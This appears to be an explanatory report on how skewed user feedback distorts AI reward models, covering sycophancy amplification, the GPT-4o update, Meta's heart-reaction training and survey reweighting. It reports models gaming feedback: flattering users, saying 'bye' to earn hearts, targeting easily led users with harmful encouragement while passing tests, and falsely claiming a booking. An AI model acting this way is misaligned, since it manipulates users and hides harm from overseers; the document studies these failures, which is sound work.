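Comparisons among Claude users give mixed results. In the interviews, people were more likely to see a threat to their job when Claude did more of the tasks in their occupation. Those in the most exposed quarter mentioned this worry three times as often as those in the least exposed quarter. The worry also rose with how much AI had sped up people's work, except that those whom AI had slowed down were worried too.

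But the June Economic Index report (Anthropic, 2026) linked survey answers from about 9,700 Claude users to samples of their sessions. The people who delegated the most work to Claude were the most optimistic about their pay, job security and the meaning of their work.

The two results may describe different people. Managers made up 23% of the second survey's respondents, and someone who directs a business can gain from automation that threatens an employee. Neither study followed people over time, so neither shows whether using Claude changed their views.

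Hybrid Horizons goes further and concludes from the interviews that people learn about AI's harms by using it. People who valued a benefit of AI, such as emotional support, often also feared the matching harm, such as emotional dependence. The correlation between the two was 0.20 for people speaking from experience and 0.07 for people speculating. The conclusion may be right, but both correlations are weak, and people with a long story to tell about their own experience have more opportunity to mention both the benefit and the harm.

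The evidence best supports the view that people who take up AI already differ from those who don't, but it doesn't show how much of the gap between the two groups this explains. The effect of using AI remains unclear, and it could reassure some people and worry others.

#### What data would settle it?

Researchers would need to know what users thought before they started using AI. Pew may already have this information for some users, because it surveys members of the same panel repeatedly. Among people who didn't use chatbots in 2024, it could compare the 2024 answers of those who have since started with the answers of those who still haven't. Suppose the future users were already 10 points less worried and the gap has since grown to 16. Ten points would then come from who takes up AI, and at most six from using it, since other changes in the new users' lives, such as a better job, could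 also have widened the gap.

For a cleaner comparison, researchers could pay a random half of a group of non-users to use an assistant for several months, much as Allcott and colleagues paid people to try Bing. They could then ask everyone, including those who stopped using it, about jobs, privacy and trust.

The role of age, sex, education and income is the easiest to check. Anthropic already has data from nearly 52,000 respondents, which it could use to compare users and non-users who are alike on these traits.

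If people who worry less about AI are the ones who choose to use it, switching an assistant on for everyone will add people who worry more to the feedback data. If instead using AI reassures people, passive users will gradually answer more like willing users, and feedback collected after a year won't show what they thought at the start.

### Which values does user feedback get wrong?

User feedback is most likely to misrepresent public opinion on issues that affect whether people use AI. Privacy is the clearest case, because more than half of non-users say it is a major reason they don't use AI. Trust in AI companies and views on how fast AI should advance are similar cases, and integrated users differed from the public on both in the expected direction.

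Ratings of an assistant's answers also don't measure whether people want AI's help at all. In the Public Record, 75% of Americans thought AI was at least as good as humans at research, but nearly half wanted no AI involvement in their own work on the tasks they thought it did best. Some of them may never ask an assistant for help with research, and those who do can rate only the answer.

Users' views are a safer guide to other people's views on questions that have little to do with the decision to use AI. Whether the government should be involved in regulating AI seems to be one of these questions. Party politics may be another, since Republicans and Democrats are equally likely to use chatbots. Counting each user once would therefore represent the two parties in roughly the right proportions, although members of one party might still send more messages or rate more answers.

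Feedback may also reflect the order of people's concerns accurately even when it misstates their strength. People who used AI daily at work worried more about job loss than about dependency, as did the public, but the figure for each concern was 10 points lower among the daily users.

These surveys mostly asked about AI's place in society, so they give less guidance on how an assistant should behave. In Anthropic's interviews, 12% of Claude users were concerned that AI is too restricted and 11% that it is too agreeable. People usually discover that an assistant is too restricted when it refuses them something, which can't happen to someone who doesn't use it. If a company loosens its rules in response, it has listened to the people whose requests the assistant refused, but not to anyone those requests might have harmed.

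## What does a model learn from this feedback?

A reward model trained on users' feedback can misrepresent people for two separate reasons. One is selection bias, where the people who gave feedback want different things from the people the company means to serve. The other is measurement error, where the feedback doesn't express what the people who gave it value. For example, someone may give a thumbs-up to praise for their business plan and a year later regret following it. A more representative sample reduces selection bias but not measurement error, because the people in that sample may also like being flattered.

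### How a skewed sample flips the reward

Suppose an assistant can respond to people's business plans with flattery or frank criticism. In this invented example, group A prefers the flattering answer 80% of the time and group B prefers it 20% of the time. Group A is 40% of the population but supplies 70% of the feedback, because each of its members submits three and a half times as many comparisons as each member of group B.

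In the feedback, the flattering answer wins 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62% of comparisons. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, an answer that wins a share P of comparisons scores ln(P / (1 − P)) higher than its rival. This gap is flattery's reward advantage in training.

| Whose answers count | Group A's share | Flattery wins | Flattery's reward advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| People in proportion to their feedback | 70% | 62% | +0.49 |
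| Everyone equally | 40% | 44% | −0.24 |

An assistant trained on the feedback learns to flatter, but it would learn to be frank if it were trained on the whole population's views.

The error grows when engineers use the reward to train the assistant. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how much for the usual kind of training, with its penalty for drifting from the starting model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by e^(β × reward) and then rescales the results so that they add up to one. The number β stands for how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the starting model flatters people half the time, the example gives these results:

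| β | Flattery after training on the feedback | Flattery after training on everyone's views |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62% | 44% |
| 5 | 92% | 23% |
| 10 | 99% | 8% |

With strong training, a company's users would get flattery almost every time, including the 60% of the population in group B, even though the company might see 62% as nearly even. Real training only approximates this formula, but it pushes the model in the same direction.

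The example also assumes that nothing in the conversation reveals which group a person belongs to. If group B phrases its questions differently, or if the assistant remembers earlier chats, the model can learn to flatter one group and be frank with the other. Group A's extra feedback then does less damage. People who never give feedback get the kind of answers that suit the raters they resemble.

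### How a reward model combines people who disagree

With more than two possible answers, the result depends on more than who took part. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that when the reward model's data leave out something that affects people's choices, such as who they are, Bradley–Terry training ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average chance of beating the others. The name comes from a voting rule that gives candidates points for their position in each voter's ranking.

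The Borda count can go against a majority. Suppose 60% of people rank a frank answer first, a flattering one second and a refusal last. The other 40% rank the flattering answer first, the refusal second and the frank answer last.

| Answer | Wins against the other two | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Frank | 60% against flattering, 60% against refusal | 60% |
| Flattering | 40% against frank, 100% against refusal | 70% |
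| Refusal | 40% against frank, 0% against flattering | 20% |

The flattering answer gets the highest reward, although most people prefer the frank answer to either alternative. If the company had left the refusal out of the comparisons, the frank answer would have had the highest reward. The sample in this example represents the population perfectly, so the result comes from the choice of answers to compare. The proof assumes that people compare every pair equally often. Companies mostly collect comparisons between answers that their current model is likely to write, so the ranking in practice can also differ from the Borda count.

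People can also gain from misreporting their views. If the 60% pretended to like the flattering answer least, its average would fall to 40% and the frank answer would win. Ordinary users rating one answer at a time are unlikely to try this, but an organised group could.

Comparisons also don't record how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions assistant on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the assistant learns to mention it less. If 80% of students are from high-income families and each loses one point of usefulness from reading about the grant, while the others each gain 20, mentioning it raises average usefulness by 3.2 points. But responses that mention it lose 80% of comparisons.

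Most customers are rich, but if most students in the population have low incomes, surveying all students would put the grant back. But if four in five students really are well off, even a perfect sample gives the same wrong result, because nobody recorded how much each person stood to gain or lose. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. Bradley–Terry training does rank answers by average benefit when people's opinions vary around the average in the same way for every answer. That condition is plausible for small differences in style, but not for a grant that decides whether someone can afford college.

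Their remedy was a reward model that predicts a range of scores for each answer. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer higher on 25% of jailbreak prompts. One of their models did so on 13% when they scored each answer by the low end of its range. A wide range can show that raters disagree with each other, but not that people outside the data disagree with all of them.

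### What happened when different people chose the model

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues) measured how much the choice of raters matters. In late 2023, the researchers paid 1,500 people born in 75 countries to talk to 21 language models. Each person wrote an opening message, received answers from up to four models and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers asked people to discuss their own values in some conversations and controversial subjects in others.

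The models' ranking depended on who rated them. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among people from the US than it did overall. A small Llama model fell seven places among people from Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven among people from Africa. But Kirk and colleagues found that random groups of 100 people often disagreed about the top ten models, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance.

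Results also depended on the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in conversations about controversial topics and worse when people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 showed the reverse. A company's most active users therefore influence its results through both their tastes and what they choose to ask about.

Kirk and colleagues then used the ratings to simulate letting different groups choose one model for everyone. The model that 100 American men rated highest tended to suit the US sample less well than the one chosen by 100 people from the whole sample. When 100 white Americans chose, the average rating across all Americans was, if anything, higher, so a company that looked only at the average would have counted the choice as an improvement even though non-white participants were worse off.

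No single model would have been most people's first choice. When the most popular model appeared next to three others, Americans gave it the top score 45% of the time, well above the 25% expected by chance.

The participants were English-speaking online workers. Companies have since replaced all 21 models, so the rankings are out of date. Current models are far more capable, and people may disagree less about which one gives the better recipe or summary. There is less reason to expect agreement about abortion or immigration, where Kirk and colleagues deliberately looked for disagreement.

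### People who leave lose their influence

Feedback also affects who stays to give more of it. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, modelled a service that regularly retrains on its current users' data. In their model, the size of a group in the next round is:

next users = current users × share who stay + newcomers

When the service gets worse for a group, a smaller share of its members stay. Because training minimises the average error over all current users, a small group has little influence on the model. It then gets worse service, loses more members and has even less influence in the next round.

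Suppose 100 newcomers from each of two groups join every month, and 95% of the first group and 80% of the second stay from one month to the next. The groups settle at 2,000 and 500 users, so the second group makes up half of the newcomers but 20% of the users. If retraining on those users' feedback changes the rates to 96% and 75%, the groups settle at 2,500 and 400, and the second group's share falls to 14%.

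Even groups that start out equal can become unequal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size that a model served equally well. Random fluctuations gave one group a slight lead, retraining enlarged that lead, and after 500 rounds the other group had almost disappeared from the data.

They also tested the idea by asking 1,000 online workers to type tweets in either African-American English or Standard American English with an autocomplete system. The workers rated the system and said whether they would keep using it, and the researchers fed these answers into their model. Under ordinary training, the simulated share of people typing African-American English who stayed was 70%. Training that gave more weight to the worst predictions raised it to 85%, with slightly worse results for the other group. The simulation relies on what workers said they would do, and the researchers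 assigned the dialects, so the workers weren't necessarily typing the way they speak.

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Meta's paper about heart reactions, provides evidence for one step of the loop in a live assistant, the Meta AI chatbot. Users whose share of thumbs-down among their first-day ratings was ten percentage points higher had 7% lower odds of still using the chatbot in the second week. This is a correlation, and it covers only people who gave a rating on their first day.

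People's reasons for staying also depend on the service. In the examples from *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019), people stay with a voice recognition system if it identifies them correctly and with a lender if it approves them. If people stay with an assistant because it agrees with them, those who want frank answers will leave, and the remaining users' feedback will favour flattery even more.

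Every new phone brings a default-on assistant a new user, which slows the loop. Being on by default also makes the loop harder to see. Someone who gave up on the assistant in March may still have it switched on in December, so the number of people who have it stays high while fewer and fewer of them give feedback.

### The GPT-4o update

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began releasing a version of GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what went wrong. The new version reached everyone on April 25. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions in response on April 27, and began to restore the previous version the next day.

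OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, which reflect whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether they follow the company's written rules, and whether users like them. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used its memory of earlier chats and brought in newer data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

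A made-up example shows how adding a signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer half a point above a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer a full point higher. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, the frank answer leads by 0.8 × 0.5 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 points. If they make up 40%, the flattering answer leads by 0.1, even though the primary signal hasn't changed.

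Before OpenAI released the update, its automated tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test, which compares versions on real users, seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so it had to weigh the testers' impressions against the favourable results, and it chose to release the update. The A/B test could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because it relied on ratings, side-by-side choices and usage, all of which can improve when a model flatters people.

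Afterwards, OpenAI said it would test for sycophancy before each release and could block a release over a model's behaviour even if the A/B test looked good. It also planned an opt-in early testing phase. That may catch problems sooner, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts.

An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. That change addresses measurement error, since people have time to find out whether the advice was good. But it could make selection bias worse, because a company can measure long-term satisfaction only among people who still use the assistant.

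#### Was this selection bias?

OpenAI's account doesn't establish that the people who rate answers are unrepresentative, though the episode is sometimes taken as proof of this. Perhaps everyone enjoys a flattering answer when they read it. If so, a perfectly representative sample of ChatGPT's users would have given the same ratings. Alternatively, people who enjoy flattery may press the thumbs-up button more often than others. Both explanations predict the same thumbs data and the same complaints after the release.

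To tell a selection problem from a measurement problem, OpenAI would have to ask a random sample of users, including people who don't normally rate answers, to rate the same ones. If this sample liked the flattering answers less than the volunteers did, selection was part of the problem. If they liked them just as much but regretted it a month later, the problem was measurement. OpenAI also changed several things at once, so its account can't show how much of the sycophancy came from thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

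### Training on heart reactions

Meta's experiment with heart reactions isolates the effect of user feedback better, because the researchers varied only the weight of this signal. Users of Meta AI can press and hold a message to give it a heart, and they do this for about 0.1% of messages. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which messages would get a heart. They then trained three versions of the assistant, giving this prediction no weight, a small weight or a larger one, and tested them on randomly assigned users.

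| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Messages containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.7% |
| Small | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| Larger | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart when they say goodbye, so in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely to get one. The assistant learned to say goodbye, and in one conversation the version with the larger weight kept saying it in reply to gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

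Users were randomly assigned to a version, so the 28% increase is real, but hearts rose only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 messages. The other 99,872 messages got no heart, and we can't tell from the test whether the people who read them liked the change. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual chat, where hearts were already common. Someone who uses Meta AI to convert units had almost no influence on the training but also got the more effusive assistant.

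The fall in helpfulness is harder to interpret because the score comes from a reward model trained on the judgements of paid experts, and the researchers argue that experts' preferences can differ from users'. Some of the 16% fall could reflect that difference. But they also found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones and sometimes penalised justified refusals. Those are failures by any standard, so the hearts didn't capture some things that matter to users.

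Meta has also trained models for chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, partly on data from users. *CharacterFlywheel* describes 15 generations of these models. Of eight new models that Meta tested against a baseline between July 2024 and April 2025, seven raised engagement, and the largest increase in depth of engagement was 19.4%. The models also got much better at following instructions, so some of the gain probably reflects real improvement. But each test lasted seven days, which is too short to show whether people tired of the characters or regretted the time they spent.

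Written reactions contain more information than a heart, but turning them into training data takes some guesswork. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, searched about 149,000 ChatGPT conversations for users saying they were pleased or displeased, and found such reactions in roughly 13%. When a user complained about an answer, the researchers recorded it as the rejected one. They then had GPT-4 summarise what the user seemed to want and write a better answer, which they recorded as the preferred one. The user never saw that answer, so the preferred answer in each comparison is a model's guess at what would have satisfied them.

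### Do people want to be agreed with?

Ratings might favour agreement even if volunteers didn't skew them. Shapira and colleagues collected factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On 30–40% of the questions, agreeing got the higher average score. When they picked the highest-scoring of several replies, agreement with the mistake became more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Feedback therefore discouraged sycophancy on most questions, but encouraged it often enough to matter.

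One explanation is that raters share the user's mistake and so mark the correction as wrong. Shapira and colleagues suspect that this is worst when people rate answers to their own questions, because then the person who holds the mistaken belief is always the one judging. Deployed assistants get nearly all their feedback this way. The researchers haven't tested the idea, but a company could do so by having both the person who asked and someone else rate the same answers.

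Anthropic's data supports the view that users can approve of a conversation they later regret. Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with the potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average conversation. When users seemed to have acted on distorted advice or adopted distorted values, the share was well below average. When they had only come to believe something false, the share was still above average, presumably because they hadn't found out. If that is right, ratings reflect a harm only once the user has noticed it.

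A large experiment suggests the opposite. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make decisions such as how to invest or how much to give away, some of them after talking to an AI model. The standard model was already sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for what a person was inclined to do than against it. When the researchers told the model to be more sycophantic, people found it less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less willing to use it again. The researchers also tested 102 other models and found no trend towards more sycophancy over time.

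This is good evidence that people don't always want more agreement, but it doesn't show that they want less than they get now. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that current models may already be close to the level users like best. Their method may also explain why the result differs from the thumbs data, because they asked everyone for a rating after each decision, whereas a company hears only from people who choose to give one. If those people like agreement more than other users do, both findings could be true, and the GPT-4o episode would have involved selection. But the experiment covered decisions in economics, and people may want more sympathy from an assistant when they ask about a break-up.

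### When there is no settled preference to measure

All of this assumes that people have a stable opinion of an answer. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that people often don't, and that researchers should check for this before training on the ratings. In PRISM, they found 683 cases where the same person had rated two nearly identical exchanges. In 20% of these, the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale.

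One participant said "Hello" to a model three times, got the same friendly greeting back and rated it 10, 50 and 100. This person probably had no opinion of the greeting and moved the slider because the task required it. Another participant gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. This person may have had real but conflicting reactions, since a neutral answer can seem balanced or evasive. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 such inconsistencies and judged that 25 showed no real preference and 14 showed a preference the person had made up on the spot.

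Unstable ratings would do little harm if they were random. In the business-plan example, flattery won 44% of comparisons when everyone was counted fairly. Suppose 30% of comparisons come instead from people with no settled view. If they choose at random, flattery's share rises to 45.8% and the frank answer still wins. If they favour whatever sounds pleasant and choose flattery 70% of the time, its share reaches 51.8% and the assistant learns to flatter, which no change in who takes part would prevent.

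In PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of raters gave scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the requests. Age, politics and other traits barely predicted who was inconsistent, so a company couldn't fix the problem by recruiting raters with different traits.

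The new verdicts may not be the right ones. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale may account for part of the 13-point gap. Some of the people removed may also have had doubts about difficult cases. Excluding them would replace measurement error with selection bias, because the data would represent only people with firm views. Ghafouri and colleagues say that nobody yet knows whether such filtering produces better reward models. They recommend asking some people the same question twice, which is cheap and would at least show a company how large the problem is.

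### A model that treats a few people differently

A model can also learn to please a small group of users in a way that harms them. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on thumbs ratings from users simulated by another AI model. In one set of conversations, users talked to a chatbot therapist about temptations such as drug use. Most gave a thumbs-up to sound advice, but 2% were easily led and gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them to give in. The chatbot learned to encourage those users and kept giving everyone else sound advice.

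In the business-plan example, group B lost out because the model couldn't tell the groups apart. Here the model could recognise the 2% from how they described themselves, and the harm depended on that. A company checking a random sample of 100 conversations would find about two bad ones on average. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference from the original model.

The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding safety data barely reduced the behaviour, even when it made up three-quarters of the training data. Having another AI model remove harmful conversations before training helped in some settings. But in a simulation where the assistant's booking tool was broken, this filtering stopped the assistant from claiming to have made a booking, and the assistant learned to talk users out of travelling instead.

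Williams and colleagues did not test real users, and the models they trained are now very old. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 showed that feedback from real users can probably push a deployed model towards harmful agreement, though the change OpenAI described affected users in general. OpenAI also reported that in some cases the model's memory of a user made the sycophancy worse. Memory gives a model the kind of information that the simulated therapist used to identify the 2%, so assistants that remember their users need checks on how they treat particular groups, including groups too small to affect the average rating.

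## When can reweighting correct the sample?

If the people who give feedback differ from the people a company wants to serve, it can count the under-represented ones more heavily, which statisticians call reweighting. It might also hope that collecting more feedback will solve the problem. It won't, and a formula from Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, shows why. When someone averages the answers they happen to receive and treats the result as the average for a whole population, the error is:

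error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

Here f is the share of the population that answers, σ is the standard deviation of everyone's opinions, and ρ is the correlation between whether people answer and what their answer is or would have been. If the two are unrelated, ρ is close to zero. The formula is plain algebra, so it holds for any sample as long as the recorded answers are accurate.

In the earlier example of 100 million answers, 80% satisfied the user, but only 72% of the million ratings were thumbs-up. One answer in 100 got a rating, so the square root is √99, or about 9.95, and σ is 0.4. An error of 0.08 then requires a correlation of only about −0.02, which most researchers would dismiss as negligible. The million ratings are about as accurate as a random sample of 25 answers, which has a typical error of σ / √25, or 0.08.

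If everyone rated twice as often, the company would have two million ratings but still get 72%. For its estimate to be as accurate as one from a random sample of 1,000, satisfied and dissatisfied users would have to submit ratings at almost the same rate, such as 0.90% and 0.97%.

The company can't work out ρ from its ratings alone, because the data includes only people who gave a rating. Estimating ρ requires knowing the true figure for the whole population, as pollsters do after an election. Meng used the 2016 US result to estimate that ρ was about −0.005 for people reporting that they would vote for Donald Trump. Even with a correlation that small, answers from 1% of eligible voters, or 2.3 million people, would be only about as accurate as answers from a random sample of 400.

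### Two surveys that were large and wrong

COVID-19 vaccination is another case where the truth is known, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared that count with three surveys that asked American adults whether they had been vaccinated.

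| Survey | Answers | Overestimate in May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, with Carnegie Mellon University | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| US Census Bureau | About 75,000 every two weeks | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | About 1,000 per wave | 4 points |

Harvard (2021) reported that the Facebook survey estimated the vaccination rate at 70% at the end of May, while the CDC's figure was 53%. Bradley and colleagues calculated that in April, an estimate from a week's 250,000 responses was about as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than 10 people.

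Both large surveys had already reweighted their answers. Facebook's weights adjusted for age, sex and state but not for education. In late March, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its weighted sample and 39% of American adults. The Census survey's vaccination rates for each level of education suggest that correcting this imbalance would have lowered the Facebook estimate by about three points, when it was about 11 points too high. The Census Bureau did weight on education and race, and still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May.

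How the surveys recruited people mattered more than how they weighted the responses. Ipsos writes to randomly chosen addresses and provides tablets and internet access to people who have neither. When Bradley and colleagues reweighted one wave of the Ipsos survey using only age and gender, the result overestimated vaccination by two percentage points, while Facebook's survey overestimated it by 11.

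*Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine* (Andridge, 2023) suggests why the weights failed. Only 0.5–1.5% of the people who saw Facebook's invitation on a given day answered it, and the Census survey's response rate was about 7%. People who opposed vaccines may have been especially reluctant to answer questions about the pandemic. If so, vaccinated people were over-represented even among people of the same age, sex, education and race, so weighting on those traits couldn't correct the bias.

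A small survey can also be wrong. Bradley and colleagues checked three more small or medium-sized surveys, and two missed the CDC's figure. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* reports that in India, the Facebook survey was off by 37% on average with about 25,000 answers, while a designed survey with about 2,700 was off by 14%.

In *Big data, big problems*, Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021) defend the Facebook survey, which they helped run. They accept that it overestimated vaccination, but they had designed it to detect changes and compare places. By early May it ranked the states by vaccination rate fairly accurately. They estimate that a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to match its ranking that summer. Bradley and colleagues object that it also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

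A skewed sample can produce the right ranking even when every individual estimate is wrong. A company might therefore learn from ratings which topics its assistant handles worst without knowing what share of answers satisfy people. But the ranking will also be wrong if people's rating habits differ enough from topic to topic.

### Three ways to reweight

Suppose an assistant has 100,000 users, half of them under 40. Of the 1,000 who rate it, 800 are under 40, and 80% of those approve. Of the 200 older raters, 50% approve, so the raw approval rate is 74%.

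Post-stratification means averaging each group separately and then combining the groups in proportion to their real sizes. Here that gives 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 50% = 65%. The result is right if raters and non-raters of the same age approve equally often. If only 40% of all older users approve, the true figure is 60%, and post-stratification removes 9 of the 14 points of error. The company also needs to know how large each group is and to have some raters in every one.

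Inverse-probability weighting weights each person in the data by one divided by their chance of being included. In the example, 1.6% of younger users and 0.4% of older users gave a rating, so each younger rater stands for 62.5 users and each older rater for 250. The 640 younger and 100 older raters who approve then stand for 65,000 users, which is again 65% of all users.

With two groups, the methods amount to the same calculation. Inverse-probability weighting becomes more useful when there are many traits, because a company can train a model to use age, country, device and activity to predict how likely each person is to rate. The weighting corrects the sample only if the predictions are accurate, everyone has some chance of rating, and that chance doesn't depend on opinion among people with the same traits.

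Unequal weights make the result less precise. In the example, the 1,000 weighted raters give about the same precision as 640 equally weighted ones. The Census survey's weights were much more unequal, so its 75,000 answers gave about the same precision as 16,000 equally weighted ones, before allowing for any bias.

Both methods run into trouble when groups get small. Sorting people by age, sex, education and country soon produces groups with one rater or none. Multilevel regression with post-stratification, or MRP, gets around this in two steps:

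1. Fit a model that predicts people's opinions from their traits. Its estimate for older women in Portugal draws on other older people, other women and other people in Portugal. Where a category has little data, the model pulls its estimate towards the average.
2. Weight each group's predicted opinion by the group's real size, as in ordinary post-stratification.

MRP still requires that raters resemble non-raters with the same traits, and that the model correctly describe how traits combine. If older women's opinions differ from what their age and sex separately would suggest, a model that just adds the two effects will misestimate them.

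### Why the Xbox polls worked

*Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls* (Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, 2015) tested MRP on polls conducted on the Xbox, a games console, in the 45 days before the 2012 US presidential election. The polls produced 750,148 interviews with 345,858 people, 93% of whom were men. People aged 18 to 29 made up 65% of the sample but only 19% of voters. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney.

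The researchers divided voters into 176,256 groups by sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. With an average of about two respondents per group, they needed the model to estimate preferences in groups with too little data. After the correction, their estimate on the day before the election was 0.6 percentage points from Barack Obama's actual share of the two-party vote. Across the 50 states and Washington, D.C., the average error was 2.5 points. The estimate for women aged 65 and over, a group unlikely to play on the Xbox, was within a point of the exit poll.

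Weighting by party, ideology and past vote probably corrected most of the sample's bias, because these predict a person's vote well. Among conservative Republicans who voted for John McCain in 2008, owning an Xbox presumably makes little difference to whom they support next. The researchers also asked for these details before a person's first poll, so that people couldn't change their stated party to match a new favourite candidate.

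They could also find out how many voters belonged to each group, from a 2008 exit poll of 101,638 people. The sample was so large that it included about 24,000 women, even though they made up only 7% of it. Without any women, the model would have had no data from which to estimate how women would vote.

Weighting on age, sex, race and education alone would probably have been less reliable. *The Mythical Swing Voter*, by Gelman, Goel and colleagues, found that campaign events in 2012 changed who answered polls more than how people planned to vote. Rothschild, Goel and colleagues (2014) also adjusted the Xbox answers for party, and found that much of the apparent change in support came from Democrats and Republicans answering at different rates. People may be less willing to answer a poll when their side is doing badly.

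For AI assistants, the closest equivalent of party is probably a person's attitude to AI, which companies don't routinely record. Demographic weights could even increase the bias. The heaviest users in Anthropic's US survey worried less than the public, even though they tended to be young and college-educated, traits associated with more worry. Weighting them to match the public's age and education would probably widen the gap in worry.

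### Willing, passive and refusing users again

In the earlier example, 53% of a population of 1,000 wanted an assistant to volunteer suggestions, but the estimate from the ratings was 78%. The 200 willing users had left 8,000 ratings, and the 700 passive users had left 700. Weighting each willing user's rating by 1/40 and each passive user's rating by 1 makes the two groups count in proportion to their sizes and lowers the estimate to 57%.

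No set of weights can bring the company's result down to 53%, because the 100 refusers left no ratings to weight. The remaining gap is just under four points. If a country of 200 million people had the same proportions, the company would have data on 180 million of them, but by Meng's formula its result would be only about as accurate as one from a random sample of 185.

To reach even 57%, the company has to know which raters are willing and which are passive, and it can't learn this from a single default. It could use activity as a substitute, since it knows how much each user writes. Suppose 80% of willing users are heavy users and 80% of passive users are light users. Suppose also that, as before, about 63% of willing users and 2.5% of passive users rate something in a given month, regardless of how heavily they use the assistant.

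Counting each rater once gives 76%. Weighting heavy and light users by their actual numbers lowers this only to 73%, because most of the light users who rate are still willing users. Weighting by a trait that is only related to the one that matters may remove only a small part of the error.

### A correction designed for chatbot ratings

Morandi and Viswanathan, the Cisco researchers who argue that silent users are happier than those who give feedback, developed a version of post-stratification for AI systems. Their software converts each request into numbers that represent its meaning and groups similar requests into topics. For each topic, a two-stage model estimates how often users give feedback and what share of that feedback is positive. Where a topic has little feedback, the model pulls its estimate towards the overall average. Finally, the software weights each topic's estimate by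 the topic's share of all requests instead of its share of the feedback.

The basic model assumes that satisfied and dissatisfied users asking about the same topic are equally likely to respond. More complex versions allow their response rates to differ.

To test the method, the researchers needed to know the true satisfaction rate, so they used UltraFeedback, a public collection of AI answers that GPT-4 had scored from 1 to 10. They took 20,000 answers and counted a score of 7 or more as satisfactory. Their software sorted about half of these answers into 18 topics, and they dropped the rest, which didn't fit any topic. About 62% of the answers were satisfactory.

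They then simulated users who gave feedback at different rates for different topics, with dissatisfied users more likely to respond. The table shows each estimate's error in percentage points. The weighting in the third column uses only the response rate for each topic.

| Dissatisfied users respond up to | Raw feedback | Inverse-probability weighting | Model with prior knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
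| As often as satisfied users | 2.5 | 0.2 | 12.5 |
| 3 times as often | 18.0 | 11.8 | 4.4 |
| 10 times as often | 36.3 | 24.6 | 7.7 |
| 30 times as often | 43.0 | 31.2 | 12.9 |

The model in the last column started from the rough assumptions that satisfied users respond about 7% of the time and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. Its errors ranged from 4 to 13 points. Four models without this information missed by 22 to 33 points when dissatisfied users responded up to ten times as often as satisfied users. Three of these estimates were far too low, and one was far too high.

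When satisfied and dissatisfied users responded equally often, the prior knowledge was wrong, and the model that used it was off by 12.5 points, while simple weighting by topic was almost exactly right.

#### Why the data can't settle it

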